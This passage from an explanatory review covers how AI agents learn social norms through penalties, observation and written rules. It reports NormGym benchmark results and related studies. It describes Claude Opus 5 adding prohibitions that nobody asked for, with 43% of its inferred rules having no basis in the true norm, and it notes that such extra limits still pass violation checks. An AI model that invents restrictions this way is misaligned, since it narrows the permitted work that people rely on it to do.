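|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative restraining bolt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | A policy |
| Separate Q-value for violations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | A policy and an estimate of future violations |
| Normative supervisor used only as a filter | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | A policy for the task |
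| Inverse reinforcement learning | No | No | No | No | Yes | A reward function |
| Constraint inference | No | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | Forbidden states, actions or features |
| Temporal-logic inference | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Formulas |
| Scheutz and Little's algorithm | No | For general obligations only | No | No | Yes | Obligatory and permitted actions, then a policy |
| Classifier trained on public sanctions | No | No | No | Yes | No | What others disapprove of, and a policy |
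| Bayesian rule induction | A list of candidates | Yes | No | No | Mostly compliant | A probability for each candidate |
| Deep Q-network in NormGym | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly compliant neighbours | A policy |
| Language model in NormGym | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly compliant neighbours | A description of the norm in words |

A penalised agent can learn to avoid violations without learning the norm, because the penalty comes from a detector that already contains the norm. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to go around the ward, and the hospital then opens a second ward on another floor. The detector flags every entry as soon as someone labels the new cells. The robot's Q-values for that floor don't yet reflect the rule, so it goes through the new ward until it has received enough penalties to change them. It also can't tell whether another robot has broken the rule. A network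 that received the label "ward" as an input might do better on the new floor, but the label would be giving it part of the information it needs to apply the norm.

Scheutz and Little consider this the most important drawback of reinforcement learning. The agent never forms a general principle, so it can't reason with one, weigh it against another or cite it to justify an action. The criticism applies to the agent more than to the whole system, since a supervisor can report which rule an action broke.

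Penalties are also a limited way for an agent to learn norms. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a sanction matters mainly because it informs everyone who observes or hears about it, and standard reinforcement learning has difficulty with this kind of learning. The only reward in the Q-learning update is the agent's own, so a robot that watches a nurse scold another robot gets no error signal from the scolding. The agents that train a classifier on public sanctions avoid this problem by learning from the record of sanctions separately from their own rewards.

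### A community with a hidden norm

Li and colleagues designed NormGym to test whether a newcomer can work out a norm without being told what it is. The newcomer enters a grid world laid out as a café, a library, a bank or one of seven other public places, with five to nine other agents. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave through a door. Shirts in three colours show each agent's social group. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on it for one step.

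The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a language model can't recall them from its training text. They fall into four families:

| Family | Number | Examples | What compliance can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door; nobody may enter a marked zone | Where the agent is going |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns; visit the marked zone before sitting down | The clock and the agent's own past moves |
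| Coordination | 16 | Queue at the counter in a zigzag, a staircase or an L | Where the others are standing |
| Allocation | 11 | At most two agents in a zone; a different door for each shirt colour | Who is already there, and who belongs to which group |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, a language model receives a picture and a description of the scene, chooses whether to move or wait, and writes down its best guess at the norm with a confidence score. Most of the other agents follow the norm, but at least one ignores it, so the newcomer can observe violations.

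The researchers then hold the guess fixed and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in a layout it has never visited. They choose starting points and goals so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals within 100 steps without a violation, so a newcomer that ignores the norm or stands still fails.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new layouts | Task success, café |
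|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Deep Q-network, fully connected | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Deep Q-network, convolutional | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
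| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm in its prompt | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

The family columns show joint success in the café. Task success ignores violations and gives half credit for reaching one goal. Four smaller open-weight models had joint success rates between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of episodes when the norm was in its prompt, against 44.0% when it had to infer the norm. About 47 percentage points of its shortfall therefore come from failing to identify the norm, and about 9 from failing to apply it. The gap was widest for queues, where stating the norm raised joint success from 20.8% to 91.7%. Li and colleagues did not run this condition with Claude Opus 5, so its failures can't be divided this way.

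The human score of 88% counts only the best result for each norm, because the researchers wanted to confirm that the tasks were solvable. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a sample of 25.

### Why the penalised agents stood still

The deep Q-networks had far more practice than the language models. Li and colleagues trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps in the café. Each network received 10 for reaching a goal and lost 0.1 per step, 5 for walking into another agent and 20 for each violation. By the reasoning of the earlier sections, the penalty for a violation is large enough to deter it. One violation cancels the reward from both goals, so an agent with perfect foresight would always prefer a compliant route.

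To find out what the penalties did, the researchers trained a second set of networks without them:

| Network | Layout | Task success without penalties | Task success with penalties | Joint success without penalties | Joint success with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Café | 100.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | Café | 98.3% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Fully connected | New | 23.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
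| Convolutional | New | 34.3% | 11.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

In the café, the penalties almost entirely stopped the agents from completing their task. Joint success rose only slightly, from 10 to 12 of 150 test episodes for one network and from 13 to 19 for the other. Each norm had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The penalties did change behaviour, though. The fully connected network completed the trip in at most 10.7% of episodes and did so without violations in 8.0%, so at least three-quarters of its completed trips were compliant. Without penalties, it completed every trip, but only one in fifteen was compliant. The penalised networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time.

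The rewards help explain the waiting. Suppose a trip takes 20 moves and agents may move only on even-numbered turns. Moving on every turn breaks the norm ten times, for a total of 20 − 2 − 200 = −182. Waiting for 100 steps totals −10. Alternating moves and waits would earn 20 − 4 = 16, but until the agent learns to do this, it scores much better by standing still than by moving on every turn. Using a forbidden door breaks the norm only once, so that trip totals −2, which is still better than waiting.

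The results partly fit this account. With penalties, the two networks had task success rates of 39% and 56% on access norms and 0% on procedure norms. But they also did badly on allocation norms, at 6% and 12%, even though an agent can break some of those norms only once per trip. One example is the norm that assigns doors by shirt colour.

The researchers removed the penalties for collisions and norm violations together, which confounds their effects. In a crowded café, an agent might stand still to avoid bumping into people. But the collision penalty was the same for every family of norms, so it can't easily explain why the networks made some progress under access norms and none under procedure norms. This suggests that the norm penalty is a large part of the cause, but only a test that removed one penalty at a time could measure its effect.

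Rewarding progress did not solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues added a reward of 6 for each step towards the goal and subtracted 6 for each step away, task success in the café rose to 39.0% and 54.7%, but joint success was 8.7% and 7.3%. The agents still rarely found compliant routes.

These figures are a poor guide to how well penalties can work when the designer knows the norm. In Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues trained for between 2.5 and 20 million steps, searched for suitable penalties for each set of norms, and gave the network the state of every automaton. NormGym's networks had one fixed penalty and no automata. Their input included the agent's last move but nothing earlier, so it could not show whether the agent had moved on both of the last two turns or had already visited the marked zone. A restraining bolt would supply that memory, but a designer must know the norm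 to compile it into an automaton.

The drop to 2.0% in new layouts is also hard to interpret. The networks may have learned only where the café's penalties were, rather than a general rule. But networks trained without penalties also lost most of their task success in new layouts, so the penalized networks may have failed at navigation before the norm came into play. Claude Opus 5 carried its norm to new layouts as a description in words, and its joint success fell by only four points.

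### Learning from one's own mistakes

The language models did most of their learning in the first 50 steps. After that, their guesses improved little, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every model's guesses, including its own, against the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its scores and disagreed with 14%.

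The guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after it observed another agent's, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a red cross. The model revised its guess only when it received a cross itself.

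A Bayesian observer that knew every violation draws a cross would have dropped that belief after one unpunished move. Even the observer described earlier, which allows for some violations going unnoticed, would have cut the odds to about a fiftieth after the first move.

The benchmark's design may account for part of the difference. The memory carried from step to step records the model's own violations in words, and keeps up to five of them after they drop out of the recent history. Other agents' violations appear only as crosses in the current picture, so they are lost unless the model mentions them in its reasoning. A simple test would be to give both kinds of violation equal space in memory. The memory design would not explain the 173 moves as easily, because the memory does include the other agents' positions.

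A newcomer that learns mainly from its own violations has to break a norm to discover it. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

An agent can also achieve joint success without an accurate idea of the norm. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final descriptions, 43% were additions with no basis in the true norm, and another 29% repeated general instructions such as avoiding collisions. For one queueing norm, the model described the queue correctly but added a route for leaving and several areas to avoid. Extra prohibitions often don't worsen test results. A delivery robot that avoided the ward, the lifts and every blue tile would pass a check for violations, as long as it could still reach the laboratory.

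### Training the skill directly

Li and colleagues also tried to teach norm learning through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. One version was rewarded for picking the true norm from a list, another for choosing a good compliant move, a third for judging whether someone else's move broke the norm, and a fourth for both choosing moves and judging them.

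| Training | Accuracy on the trained exercise, before → after | Joint success on unseen norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Moves and judgements together | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model learned the exercises, including on norms it had never encountered. But the best joint success rate was 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes. The model trained to judge others was right four times out of five but never completed a trip without a violation.

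Joint success is a demanding measure because a single violation makes the whole episode a failure. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking the norm on each move would finish a 20-move trip without a violation only about 36% of the time. Small errors adding up could therefore explain some of the weak transfer, but not all of it, because the trained models' guesses still hardly changed after they observed other agents. The test was also fairly easy, since every unseen norm came from the same family as the training norms. It is unknown whether a larger model would gain more.

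### Separating the norm from habits

A newcomer that copies everyone around it may comply without identifying any norm. To check this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect record on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors. In one, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

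Another experiment found much more indiscriminate copying. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, in a group that discusses difficult exam questions. The group enforces one of 48 invented norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others withhold their reasoning. When it could remember only its last ten discussions, the newcomer failed to learn the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%.

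The researchers then added modules in which a second, often larger, model looks for the norm and edits the newcomer's messages to fit. This helped, but how much it helped depended on the model and the kind of norm. When individual members of the group had harmless habits, such as using a particular symbol, the modules copied those habits along with the norm. The modules that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits.

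Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no drawback, because it gets the newcomer into the discussion. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a drawback by limiting answers to 200 words and giving the others time-consuming habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the modules kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the study, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half.

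Two differences between the studies could explain their results. Li and colleagues retested only norms that the model had already mastered. Their feedback was also more specific, because a red cross marks a single move. A refusal in Wynn and colleagues' experiment applies to a whole message, which may contain the norm's symbol, two habits and an invented word, so it rules out far fewer explanations than a red cross does.

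### Knowing that there is a norm to find

In NormGym, the newcomer is told that a social norm may apply and is asked to infer it. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) measures how much such a hint matters. Its benchmark has 38 group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with practical advice instead of sympathy. A model reads the chat and writes the next message. Nobody sanctions anyone, so the model's only evidence of the norm is how the others behave.

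| Model | Compliance without a hint | When told that a norm may be relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Average of all eight models | 33.2% | 46.1% |

The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse with it. Where the hint helped, the model could evidently work out the norm but had not done so unprompted. NormGym's results may overestimate how well a newcomer would behave if nobody told it to look for a norm.

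In LoSoNA's chats, two models learned a good deal from others' compliance alone, which complicates the finding that models learn little from it. These norms are easier to recognise, however, because they resemble ways real friends talk. The set is small, and a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the answers, including Gemini's own.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published NormGym results for models newer than those in the original study. Claude Opus 5's 55.3% is therefore the best published score, but current models may be able to do better.

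### How far NormGym resembles a real community

The newcomer's job is easier than it would be in a real hospital because there is only one norm to find, it never changes during an episode, and a cross immediately marks every violation. Hospital staff overlook some violations and complain about others hours later. The group-chat benchmark *SCENE* (2026) is based on the observation that friends may respond to an awkward message with a joke, silence or gossip, so a newcomer first has to recognise the reaction as a sanction.

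Other simplifications make the job harder. The other agents follow a script, so the newcomer can't ask them anything. In the simulated park described earlier, asking let newcomers settle on the right norm. The norms are also arbitrary, so the newcomer can't work them out from their purpose, as people often do. A robot that knew why hospitals close wards could guess the rule from a sign about infection, but nothing about a café explains why customers should queue in a zigzag. The score of 55.3% could therefore be higher or lower than an agent would get in a real workplace.

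The results for the networks trained from scratch with penalties are even narrower, because they come from one algorithm, the deep Q-network, with one penalty size and no memory. Li and colleagues did not test proximal policy optimisation, which handled deadlines better than a deep Q-network in Pac-Man, or any of the architectures in the table that infer norms from demonstrations or sanctions.

### The case for giving an agent its norms

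NormGym's own results are a good argument for giving an agent its norms whenever somebody can write them down. Adding a sentence to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt more than doubled its joint success, a much larger gain than fine-tuning gave the smaller model.

Written norms also support guarantees. The theorems about penalties and rankings described earlier start from a specification of what counts as a violation, and a guarantee that the robot will break a rule as rarely as possible means little if the rule is a guess. Auditors can also read written norms. Neufeld and colleagues give transparency and auditability as reasons many people want explicit constraints on autonomous systems.

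Many important norms are already written into law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should draw on law because in a democracy it ideally comes from transparent and publicly accountable procedures. Companies, by contrast, often choose the rules for their AI systems with little public input. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues present the law as a minimum standard that other methods can build on. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a stronger proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, that AI agents should refuse to act illegally even when breaking the law would benefit the people they work for.

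Using the law this way is harder than copying out a statute. Kolt and colleagues list decisions designers would have to make, including which country's law applies, how to interpret it and how certain compliance has to be. A system might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where the people it affects live. Some legal concepts are also hard to apply to machines. A labelling function can record that a robot took a parcel, but a rule against theft may depend on intent, and it is unclear when the label "intended" would be true of a robot.

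### The case for learning them

Most workplace norms are not in any statute. Staff may expect a robot to wait while a family says goodbye, or to use the service lift during visiting hours. Wynn and colleagues argue that such norms are too numerous, too local and too quick to change for a model to learn them all in training. An agent that can't pick them up may also lose the cooperation it needs, as happened in their experiment when the newcomer that broke the norm lost access to everyone else's reasoning.

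Auditability is a reason to make norms explicit, but an agent can learn explicit norms, so it is a weaker objection to learning than it first seems. Scheutz and Little's algorithm produces a readable list of obligations, and the language models in NormGym write their guesses in a few sentences. A hospital could have its robot observe for a week and then list the norms it has inferred. The staff could correct the list, which would mean deleting a lot if the descriptions were like Claude Opus 5's, and compile the result into violation specifications.

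A correct list could still include bad habits, like the speeding a simulated car picked up from other drivers. Kolt and colleagues' idea of a lower bound suggests that an agent should adopt local customs only where they don't conflict with the written rules.

The strongest reason to choose one approach over the other is how much damage a violation does. Current models learn norms mainly by breaking them and being corrected. This is tolerable when the norm is which side of the corridor robots should travel on, but no hospital would let a robot learn the rule about its operating theatre that way.

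Both approaches have trouble when circumstances change. If the hospital moves its ward and nobody updates the floor plan, a robot with a written rule will keep avoiding empty rooms and start driving past patients. A robot that learned the rule might be corrected for entering the new ward, but not for continuing to avoid the old one. It could learn that the old rule had lapsed by noticing that others now walk through the old ward freely, but the models in NormGym used this kind of evidence least.
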